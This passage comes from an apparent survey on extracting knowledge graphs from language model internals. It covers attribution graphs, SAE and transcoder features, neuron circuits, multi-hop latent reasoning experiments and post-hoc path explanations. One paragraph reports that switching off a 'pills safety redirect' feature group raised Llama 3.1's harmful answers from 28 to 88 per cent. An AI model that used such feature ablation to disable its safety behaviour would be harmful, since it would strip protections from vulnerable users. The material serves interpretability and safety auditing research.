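The simplest calculation counts how often two features are active in the same text. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, treat a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold for that feature. The weight of an edge is the Jaccard index, the same measure of overlap that the miniGPTKB study used to compare crawls. If N(a) is the number of sentences with feature a, it is:

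J(a, b) = N(a and b) / (N(a) + N(b) − N(a and b))

Suppose a feature for lungs is present in 40 sentences, a feature for oxygen in 60, and both in 20. The edge between them has a weight of 20 / (40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25. A feature for the human body might be present in 500 sentences and share 30 with lungs. It overlaps with lungs more often than oxygen does, but its edge has a weight of only 30 / 510, or about 0.06, because it is present in so many sentences.

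A co-occurrence edge has no direction and doesn't show that one feature affects the other. It may also reflect the text more than the model. Biology books mention lungs and oxygen together, so any model with a feature for each would produce an edge between them, even if it had never learned how they are related.

### Edges through a transcoder

Winnicki and colleagues draw directed edges by placing a transcoder between two SAEs, one for an earlier layer and one for the next. They call the transcoder's own features latents. For each token, they calculate how much evidence there is that a latent connected a source feature to a target feature:

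evidence = (source active: 1 or 0) × (match between source and latent) × (activation of the latent) × (match between latent and target) × (target active: 1 or 0)

The matches are dot products, with negative values set to zero. If lungs and oxygen are both active, the matches are 0.5 and 0.3, and the latent's activation is 4, the evidence is 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The edge's weight is the sum of the evidence from all latents and all tokens in a sentence. Multiplying only the two matches gives a second graph, which shows the connections the transcoder could make on any text.

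This formula can credit the wrong feature. A barely active source counts as much as a strongly active one, even if other features contributed most of the latent's activation. The target may also have been active before the latent contributed anything. Setting negative matches to zero hides cases where one feature suppresses another. Winnicki and colleagues say that their scores do not fully account for the computation, and they name attribution as the most important next step.

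### Edges for one prompt

Attribution divides up the credit more carefully. An edge's weight is proportional to the source's activation, so a barely active source gets little credit. Ameisen and colleagues calculate these edges as follows:

1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Each feature reads from the hidden state at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones.
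2. **Build a replacement model.** The transcoder takes the place of all the feed-forward layers. The attention layers stay.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** At every token and layer, they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling of hidden states at their values from the original run.
4. **Calculate the edges.** With those values fixed, the input to each feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges.
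5. **Prune the graph.** They remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer.
6. **Test it.** They change features in the original model and check whether the effects fit the graph.

Before the correction in step 3, the replacement model is a rough copy. With 10 million features, it gave the same top token as the 18-layer model on 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard because the team had left out tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on a narrow set of the study's own prompts.

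The corrected model matches the original perfectly, but this is not evidence that the features explain the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the added terms absorb everything the transcoder missed. These terms are also specific to one prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected model therefore behaves like the original only on that prompt.

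The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. Suppose the output "basketball" receives contributions of 3 from features for basketball, 1.5 from features for naming a sport, −0.5 from other features and 1 from error nodes. The total is 5, and the fifth that comes from error nodes is unexplained. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal.

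#### Pruning

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues first convert each node's incoming edges into shares, ignoring their signs. In the basketball example, the absolute values add up to 6, so the features for basketball have a share of 3 / 6 = 0.5. If Michael Jordan features supply 40 per cent of the input to those features, their influence on the answer along this path is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With the shares in a matrix A, the total influence over paths of every length is:

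B = A + A² + A³ + …

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Pruning also makes the graph less complete. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27.

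People then group similar features into "supernodes" and label them, which takes a lot of work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce that work. Readers usually see diagrams of these groups, which involve human judgement as well as calculation.

#### Checks by intervention

A close match between a graph's outputs and the original model's doesn't show that the graph is right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that two mechanisms with identical outputs would pass an output-matching test equally well, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original model. Intervening on the original model is a stronger test.

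For the Michael Jordan prompt, the graph has one path from the name to basketball and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the features at the start of either path changed the probability of "basketball" a lot but changed the features on the other path much less. This supports the idea that the two paths run in parallel.

Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually switching off the first feature. This is good but not perfect agreement, and several details of the method make confirmation easier:

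- The experiments keep attention fixed, as the graph does. Under that condition, Ameisen and colleagues explain, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. If the graph has a path from A to B to C, suppressing A will reduce B nearly automatically, and only the effect on C is a real test.
- The team usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.
- Setting a feature to zero often did too little, so they often had to push it to a negative value that it would never normally have.

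Changing one feature had similar effects in the corrected replacement model and the original model after one layer, but the differences grew with every further layer. Short paths in these graphs are therefore more reliable than long ones.

The method also leaves out how the model decides where to attend. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that information from the text of option B led to the answer "B", but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which is what an auditor of factual knowledge would most want to see.

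A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify the path. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into a few early ones, and the chain disappeared. This made the graph easier to read, but less faithful if the original model does use that chain.

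#### One graph for all prompts

An auditor would prefer a single graph of everything the model has learned. The weights between transcoder features don't depend on the prompt, but they don't provide such a graph because millions of features share the same hidden states, which gives almost every pair some weight. Ameisen and colleagues found many weights, even among the largest positive ones, that connected features never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

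To fix this, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. This made the edges much more readable, but the result depended so heavily on co-activation that it was close to being a co-occurrence graph again. Limiting the features to those active on a narrow task worked better. For two-digit addition, most of the edges made sense.

Attribution graphs also require a lot of computation up front. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one high-end H100 chip takes about 210 hours for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for the one with 9 billion. Anthropic has since published the code for making the graphs, which helps outsiders who have access to a model's weights.

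### A knowledge graph from a biology textbook

Winnicki and colleagues aimed for a broader graph by limiting it to one subject. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's open model Gemma 2. Their SAEs covered layers 20 and 21 and had about 65,000 features each, and the transcoder between them had about 16,000. They proceeded as follows:

1. **Make a shortlist of features.** They ran the model on a biology textbook and, for contrast, on textbooks about world history and geology. They favoured features that were more active in the biology book and concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters. This removes many features for punctuation, grammar and general textbook language.
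2. **Judge each feature.** An automatic judge received a description of the feature, sentences from the biology and contrast books, and the titles of the relevant chapters. It decided whether the concept was visible in the sentences, belonged to biology and was distinctive.
3. **Build two graphs.** A co-occurrence graph covers the whole book, while a transcoder graph shows the pathways active in one chosen sentence.
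4. **Compress the sentence graph.** They arranged the features in a tree according to the similarity of their descriptions. A branch can collapse into a single node, but only if no active edge connects two features within it.
5. **Label the edges.** An automatic process turns the evidence for each edge into a short phrase.

The last step labels the edges with phrases, which is their reason for calling the result a knowledge graph. For a co-occurrence edge, the labelling process receives sentences in which both features are present and others in which only one is. It first checks that the sentences support both concepts, then proposes a phrase. Comparing the two sets of sentences helps when a feature's description is misleading. In one case, an edge connected "yellow" with "national parks", but the shared sentences were mostly about Yellowstone, so the edge had nothing to do with the colour.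 For a transcoder edge, the process uses the sentences with the strongest evidence for that pathway, and the phrase must express the edge's direction.

#### Recovering the chapters

Winnicki and colleagues tested the co-occurrence graph by checking whether it reflected the textbook's organisation. They assigned each feature to the chapter where it was most prominent and measured how strongly features from the same chapter were connected. The last column shows the average distance between features from the same chapter divided by the average distance between features from different chapters, so a value of 1 would mean no grouping by chapter.

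| Unit for counting co-occurrence | Edge weight within one chapter | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 81% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23% | 0.98 |

The test that gave impressive-looking results for sentences and paragraphs is partly circular, because the shortlist favours features that concentrate in particular chapters and the judge is given chapter titles. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the filter uses chapter statistics, but stress that they did not use chapters to draw or cluster the graph. Even so, two features that each occur mainly in one chapter and often share sentences will usually belong to the same chapter.

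The paper also has no baseline for these figures. A graph linking ordinary words that share a sentence in the textbook would probably recover many chapters without a language model. A model with random weights would be another useful baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues cite research in which SAEs trained on such models still produced features with plausible descriptions, although the models had learned nothing. A fairer test would choose the features using different biology books and then compare the graph with both baselines.

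#### Checking the edges

There is a stronger case that the transcoder graph describes the model, but Winnicki and colleagues do not report any interventions in the paper or its appendices. For example, they did not switch off a source feature to see whether the target became weaker. They describe an edge as an explanation of how one concept appears to lead to another, not as a literal claim about unique causes in the model. In the abstract, they say that the graph enables audits of whether reasoning is faithful, but in the discussion they leave it to future work to show that such graphs are more faithful than a model's written reasoning.

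They also don't measure how often the edge labels are right. The labelling process rejects vague phrases and ones that repeat the names of the features, but the remaining phrases could still be wrong. The triples may also come from the textbook rather than from Gemma. For example, if the textbook states that lungs take in oxygen, the process can label the edge "take in" by reading that sentence. Adding false sentences to the text would help to distinguish the two sources, as with the triples that Wang and colleagues harvested from Wikipedia.

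Labels need checking even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues at first misread some of the addition features. For example, they thought one feature was for sums ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores automatic labels by having one language model describe a group of nodes and another predict, from that description alone, which words activate the group and which outputs it promotes. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the measured values. On eight groups from one circuit, model-written descriptions averaged 0.77 for activating words and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for descriptions by a human expert.

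They also tested groups by intervention. Llama 3.1 gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of its answers to a manipulative question about leftover pills. When the team switched off a group labelled "pills safety redirect", the figure rose to 88 per cent, as the label suggests it would. These tests concern nodes, but similar ones could check the edge labels in Winnicki and colleagues' graph. A second model could use an edge's label to predict which new sentences activate that pathway, and an intervention could show whether the pathway matters.

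### How reliable the features are

All of these graphs except those built from neurons depend on a learned dictionary of features, which is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, and their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had an error of 21.7 per cent. Some of this error may be noise, but some probably comes from concepts that the dictionary lacks. If the dictionary has no feature for Alton, the graph can't include an edge from Alton to Illinois, even if the model has learned the connection.

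Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had split the concept into several features for different contexts. Larger dictionaries split concepts more finely.

A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a dictionary might contain features for New York and Los Angeles, along with one for all other US cities. An auditor who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat New York as a US city.

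The dictionary also depends on the SAE's random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in these values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the hidden states, not a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

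Gerasimov and colleagues got a higher figure with 96 smaller dictionaries for GPT-2. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. A feature counted as recurring if another dictionary had one pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

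An edge can exist in a second dictionary only if both of its nodes recur there. If nodes recurred independently, the chance of both recurring would be 56 per cent at a recurrence rate of 75 per cent per node, and 9 per cent at a rate of 30 per cent. The true figures depend on which features an auditor uses, because some recur more often than others. In GPT-2, many features appeared in nearly every dictionary and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

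Removing the stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. But the unstable features weren't just noise, because as a group they covered a similar region of the hidden states in each dictionary, although each training run divided that region differently. An auditor could train several dictionaries and keep only the features that recur, much as one might repeat a crawl to find the triples a model gives consistently.

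### Going back to neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so a graph of them involves no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on a second training run. The usual objection is that the graph would be too large, because each concept is spread over so many neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this objection is weaker than it seemed. They looked for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". To test a circuit, they set everything of the same kind outside it to its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred "have" to "has":

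faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no nodes) / (preference of the full model − preference with no nodes)

If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the preference with no nodes is 0, faithfulness is 0.75. This measure is narrower than faithfulness in general, since it only shows whether a set of nodes is enough for one task.

About 200 neurons were enough for an almost perfectly faithful circuit, roughly as few as with SAE features. Many earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layer, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, which holds the non-linear steps fixed much as Ameisen and colleagues do, closed the remaining gap with SAE features. Results were similar for two Gemma 2 models.

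Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features gave much better graphs than neurons did. But they set all weakly active neurons to zero in their comparison, and Arora and colleagues argue that this is not a fair test of a graph that can use every neuron. The verb task is also simple, so it doesn't show that 200 neurons would be enough for harder tasks.

A small circuit can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues traced questions about state capitals, the circuit for one example had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. One neuron that promoted "Austin" had a description about words ending in "un". Another seemed to help the model get from a state to its capital, and changing its activation alone made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 questions. Some single neurons therefore make good nodes, but people have to find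 them.

Readability is a problem for SAE circuits too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a faithfulness of only 0.21 for the circuits that one well-known study of SAE features actually interpreted. These circuits were small enough for people to understand but explained little of the model's behaviour.

These results suggest that any graph of learned features should be compared with a graph of neurons. An auditor can start with neurons to find which parts of a model produce an answer, without the added work and errors of a dictionary. Learned features are worth using despite these drawbacks if they make the graph easier to understand without making it less faithful. The auditor can test this by building both graphs for the same prompts.

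## Whether a model reasons along the paths of its graph

A reader can combine facts in an extracted graph to predict how the model will answer questions that need several of them. For example, a reader who follows the edges from Dallas to Texas to Austin will expect the model to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Even if the model gives that answer, it may not have combined the same two facts to reach it.

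### The hypothesis and its rivals

Take two triples that share a bridge entity, (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃). The hypothesis is that a model that holds both will answer the two-step question about e₁ by joining them:

e₃ = r₂(r₁(e₁))

The model gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin before it writes anything, which researchers call latent reasoning. If it wrote "Dallas is in Texas" first, it would have only a single-step question left to answer.

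There are at least three other explanations for how a model might respond, and they make different predictions about what happens if someone replaces Texas with California inside the model:

| Explanation | What the model does | Answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Join | Gets from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin | Sacramento |
| Memorised association | Links "Dallas" and "capital" directly to Austin | Austin |
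| Guess from frequency | Names a capital that is common in text, whatever the city | The same guess |
| Late join | Reaches Texas only after the layers that could supply its capital | Still a wrong answer |

A model can answer correctly by joining facts, recalling a memorised association or making a lucky guess, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which it did. When the answer is wrong, a tester can tell whether the model was missing a fact or joined the facts too late only by checking each fact separately.

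When testers do check, they find many failures. In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of questions that a model gets wrong although it answers every part correctly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, gave two older open models questions with two to four steps. Their counts imply the following success rates on questions for which the model had all the single facts right:

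| Steps | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 44% | 59% |
| Three | 27% | 41% |
| Four | 19% | 41% |

So for these models, a path of true edges that the model can produce one at a time only roughly predicts its answer. The figures may also include successes that came from shortcuts.

### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each half of a join separately. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

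To test whether the model recalls the bridge entity, they took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the model's last step, which converts a hidden state into token probabilities. The recall score is the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or "the singer" to "a plagiarist". If the model identifies the singer, the score should be higher for the original description than for the changed ones.

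To test whether the model uses the bridge entity, they nudged the hidden state x in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

new x = x + α × (gradient of the recall score)

They then checked whether the model's answer became more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token after the two-step and the one-step prompt, the similarity is:

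consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is small when both prompts make the same tokens likely. The comparison uses the model's own one-step answer, right or wrong, so it also works for false beliefs.

The table shows how often each test succeeded in Llama 2, at the best layer. Chance is 50 per cent in every row.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
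|---|---|---|---|
| Higher recall than with a different song or other subject | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Higher recall than with a different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| More consistent answer after the nudge | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the bridge entity more often but didn't use it more often. The smallest model both recalled and used it on at most 46 per cent of prompts. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but close to the 45 per cent expected if recall and use were independent, given their separate rates of 71 and 64 per cent. The model was apparently not much more likely to use the bridge entity on prompts where it recalled it.

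Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. When the question asked for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the recall test with a different anthem succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and the nudge in 82 to 89 per cent. But the nudge measures only the direction of a tiny change, so even these results don't show how much the answer depended on the bridge entity.

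Inserting the bridge entity directly has a larger effect. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) used prompts that describe something without naming it, and added the missing name to the hidden states of GPT-2 models. For a prompt about the Great Barrier Reef, this means adding "The Great Barrier Reef" at a middle or late layer. The best insertions raised the probability of the right answer by up to 424 per cent, or about fivefold. This fits the idea that the models had failed to recall the bridge entity, but adding a name could also make related words more probable without the model combining the two facts.

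### Ruling out shortcuts

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to remove questions that a model can answer without joining facts. They started with 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped a question if the model still gave the right answer after either of two cuts:

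- "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song, so a correct answer is probably a guess at someone famous.
- "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the relation to the song, so a correct answer suggests a direct association between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono.

This removed 10 to 14 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. A model that had memorised the complete sentence could still pass, because neither cut contains it.

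Researchers can make memorisation less likely by choosing subjects and answers that seldom appear together in text. For example, they can ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. On a later test set built this way, success depended heavily on the type of bridge entity, with models joining facts far more reliably through a country than through a year.

Invented facts give even more control, since nobody has written about them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models failed to join two of these facts, but could join an invented fact with a real one. They can't have seen the combined answer, so this is good evidence that they really joined the two facts. Their failure with two invented facts suggests that facts from later training behave differently from those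 a model learned at the start.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled the entire training set. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models' accuracy reached at least 97 per cent on single-step questions, but only about 1 per cent on two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born.

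They then added training texts that joined two facts about some of the people. Afterwards they trained the model to answer questions about three quarters of those people and tested it on the rest. The results depended on the form of the added texts:

| Added texts | Two-step questions about people in these texts | Two-step questions about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that leave out the bridge entity | 54% | 1% |
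| Sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Triples that leave out the bridge entity | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples of both kinds | 76% | 1% |

Nothing Karmim and colleagues tried helped with people who had never appeared in a joined text. They suggest that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to join facts. If so, even the 76 per cent reflects something close to memorisation. Scores on three-step questions stayed at 1 or 2 per cent.

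These results show that a model can hold both edges and still be unable to follow the path. It is unclear whether large models have the same limit, because the largest model tested had 774 million parameters and its facts appeared only in short biographies. Ordinary text, by contrast, contains many sentences that already combine facts about Texas.

### Joins that come too late

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a join can fail because it starts too late. Biran and colleagues looked for such failures by decoding hidden states with Patchscopes. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, John Lennon would typically become readable at the end of "the performer of Imagine" around layer 8, and Yoko Ono at the end of the whole prompt around layer 17. Between those layers, attention carries information from the first position to the second.

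They also examined questions that a model got wrong even though it answered both parts correctly. Across six models, the bridge entity was readable in 41 to 78 per cent of these failures, compared with 46 to 75 per cent of the successes. Decoding an edge from "Imagine" to John Lennon therefore does little to predict whether the model will reach Yoko Ono. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in the failures, as expected if the join happens late, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

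#### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues suspected that later layers lack some of the facts that earlier layers can supply. Their test, back-patching, gives a hidden state a second chance to pass through the earlier layers:

1. Run the model on a question it gets wrong, and save the hidden state of one token after a late layer.
2. Run the same question again, and put the saved state in the same position at an earlier layer.
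3. Let the model continue, and check whether it now gives the right answer.

This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token. The model received no new facts, so in these cases it must have been able to produce the answer under some conditions.

The percentages overstate how well back-patching works, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some answers will be right by chance. Patching in unrelated hidden states at the same pairs would show how many. Back-patching can diagnose failures but not prevent them, because there is no way to know in advance which pair will work.

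#### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model follows a path one edge at a time, each bridge entity should become readable before the entities that depend on it. Liu and colleagues found this order for two-step questions but not for longer ones. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-step question became readable at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject around layer 6.

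Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many related facts in parallel and later selects among them, and that an early hint of the answer can influence the selection. Their interventions suggest that such hints matter more in weaker models and for longer questions.

Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy, and *From Parameters to Answers* showed that readable information may not yet affect the answer. The order in which entities become readable is therefore weak evidence of the order in which the model uses them. Even so, the results give an auditor little reason to treat a four-edge path as a record of four successive steps.

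### Replacing Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Dallas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues tests a join more directly because it changes the bridge entity and observes the effect on the answer. California features made Claude 3.5 Haiku switch its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues found these features by computing a second attribution graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. A purely memorised association between Dallas and Austin would not predict the switch.

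They also suppressed other groups of features one at a time:

| Suppressed features | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas becomes weaker; features for naming a capital hardly change | Other state capitals |
| Capital | Features for naming a capital become weaker; Texas hardly changes | – |
| Naming a capital | – | Words that are not capitals |

The model thus seems to work out the state and the kind of answer separately and then combine them. But the direct path from Dallas to Austin is also active, so there may be no simple answer to which of the two produced "Austin". A knowledge graph would show the path through Texas but not how much the direct path contributes.

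This is strong evidence that a join can happen, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Some swaps with places other than US states changed the answer only with a stronger intervention.

### What an edit does to dependent facts

If a model answers questions by joining edges, changing one edge should change every answer that depends on it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) treats the model's knowledge as a graph and defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that must also change, appear or disappear.

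Their benchmark contains about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. Two of these involve joins:

- **The edit changes the first edge of a path.** If an editor moves Dallas to Illinois, the capital of the state containing Dallas should become Springfield.
- **The edit changes the second edge.** If an editor makes Houston the capital of Texas, the answer to the Dallas question should become Houston, although the edit never mentioned Dallas.

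The other tests cover logical consequences (if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling), alternative names for the subject, other correct objects of the same relation, and unrelated facts about the subject.

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the edited fact but often failed to change other facts that follow from it. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three methods, but was still far from perfect.

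If an edit spreads to a two-step answer, that is good evidence that the model joins the two facts, because the original training text would have supported the old answer. If the edit doesn't spread, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised an answer that the edit didn't touch, or the edit may be too narrow. ROME, for example, changes how one layer responds to the hidden state of a named subject, but the Dallas question never names Texas. If the model works out Texas at a different token or after the edited layer, it could join the two facts and still use the old capital.

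An auditor checking that an edit has removed a dangerous fact should therefore also test answers that depend on it.

### Two, three and four steps in recent models

Most of the experiments so far used models that are now old or small. Greenblatt (2026) tested much stronger ones in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. "No-CoT" means without chain of thought, the reasoning a model can write before its answer. The models had to respond immediately to questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

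The questions join facts that rarely occur together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Greenblatt also aimed for guessing the most common answer to succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. He avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president" because a model may treat such a phrase as just another name for the person, in this case Andrew Johnson, which would reduce a two-step question to one step.

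| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated Gemini's scores.

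If Gemini made each join correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would correctly answer 36 per cent of three-step questions, which need two joins. It got 34 per cent right. At the same rate it would get about 22 per cent of four-step questions right, since they need three joins, but it got almost none. Running out of layers would explain such a sudden drop, although the longer questions may also have been harder in other ways.

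But the number of layers isn't the only limit. The table's scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini scored 46 per cent on two steps and 18 per cent on three. Filler gives the model more tokens at which to compute but no extra layers, so at least some of the failures must have a cause other than too few layers.

Recalling two independent facts at once is also easier than using one to find the other. When the prompt repeated the question five times, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two numbers from separate facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, in 85.7 per cent of cases. On two-step questions, it scored lower than Opus 4, which answered 31 per cent correctly.

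These measurements are almost a year old. Greenblatt found that performance had been improving and expected that to continue, so today's models may no longer fail at four steps.

### When a path predicts the answer

Whether the model can write out its steps makes the biggest difference. In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7 per cent of the single-step questions and, when it could reason in writing, 96.8 per cent of the longer ones. When a model reasons in writing, a path of edges that it reliably produces predicts its answer well. An auditor who finds two harmless edges that together reveal something dangerous should assume that the model can combine them.

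Without written reasoning, the prediction is reasonable only for strong models and short paths through familiar entities. When Greenblatt limited the questions to facts he considered better known, Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31 to 52 per cent, but Gemini's fell from 60 to 53 per cent, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Paths that pass through a year, rely on facts added in later training or have more than two edges deserve less confidence, unless tests of the particular model show otherwise.

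A missing path is also weak evidence that a model can't answer a question. A model that directly associates Dallas with Austin can name the capital of the state containing Dallas even if its graph has no edge from Dallas to Texas.

An auditor with access to a model's weights can test whether it follows a particular path by replacing the bridge entity and seeing whether the answer changes to match. An auditor who can only ask questions can use the model's mistakes. If a model that consistently places Alton in Missouri names Jefferson City as the capital of the state where Miles Davis was born, it is unlikely to have memorised that answer, because hardly any text would contain it. As long as the model doesn't also say "Jefferson City" for people born elsewhere, the false edge is better evidence of a join than a true edge could be.

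## Explanations drawn from a graph after the prediction

People also use graphs to explain answers that a model has already given. The usual procedure is:

1. Match the entities in the question and the answer to nodes in a graph.
2. Search the graph for a path between them.
3. Turn the path into a sentence and present it as the reason for the answer.

If a model answers "Austin" to the question about Dallas, the explanation might be that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023) describes how recommender systems also explain their choices with paths, by selecting a path from a user to a product and fitting it into a ready-made sentence. *LMExplainer* (2023) gives an example from a method called PathReasoner, which explained the answer "reading" with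 a path from "quietly" to "quiet" to "library" to "reading". PathReasoner offered four such paths, some of them redundant, so it was hard to tell which, if any, was the real reason.

A post-hoc explanation is made after the prediction, by a method separate from the one that produced it. Attribution graphs are post-hoc too, but they are computed from the model's activity on the prompt, while a path search may use nothing from the model except its answer.

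### Plausible or faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and wrongly believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

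People can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would already need to know how the model works. The human studies in *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning* (2023), in which people preferred graphs to other kinds of explanation, are therefore evidence only of plausibility. The scoring guide in *GraphWalker* (2026) also measures only plausibility. It awards 10 out of 10 to a path that is complete, valid and direct, so a path could earn full marks even if the model had memorised the answer.

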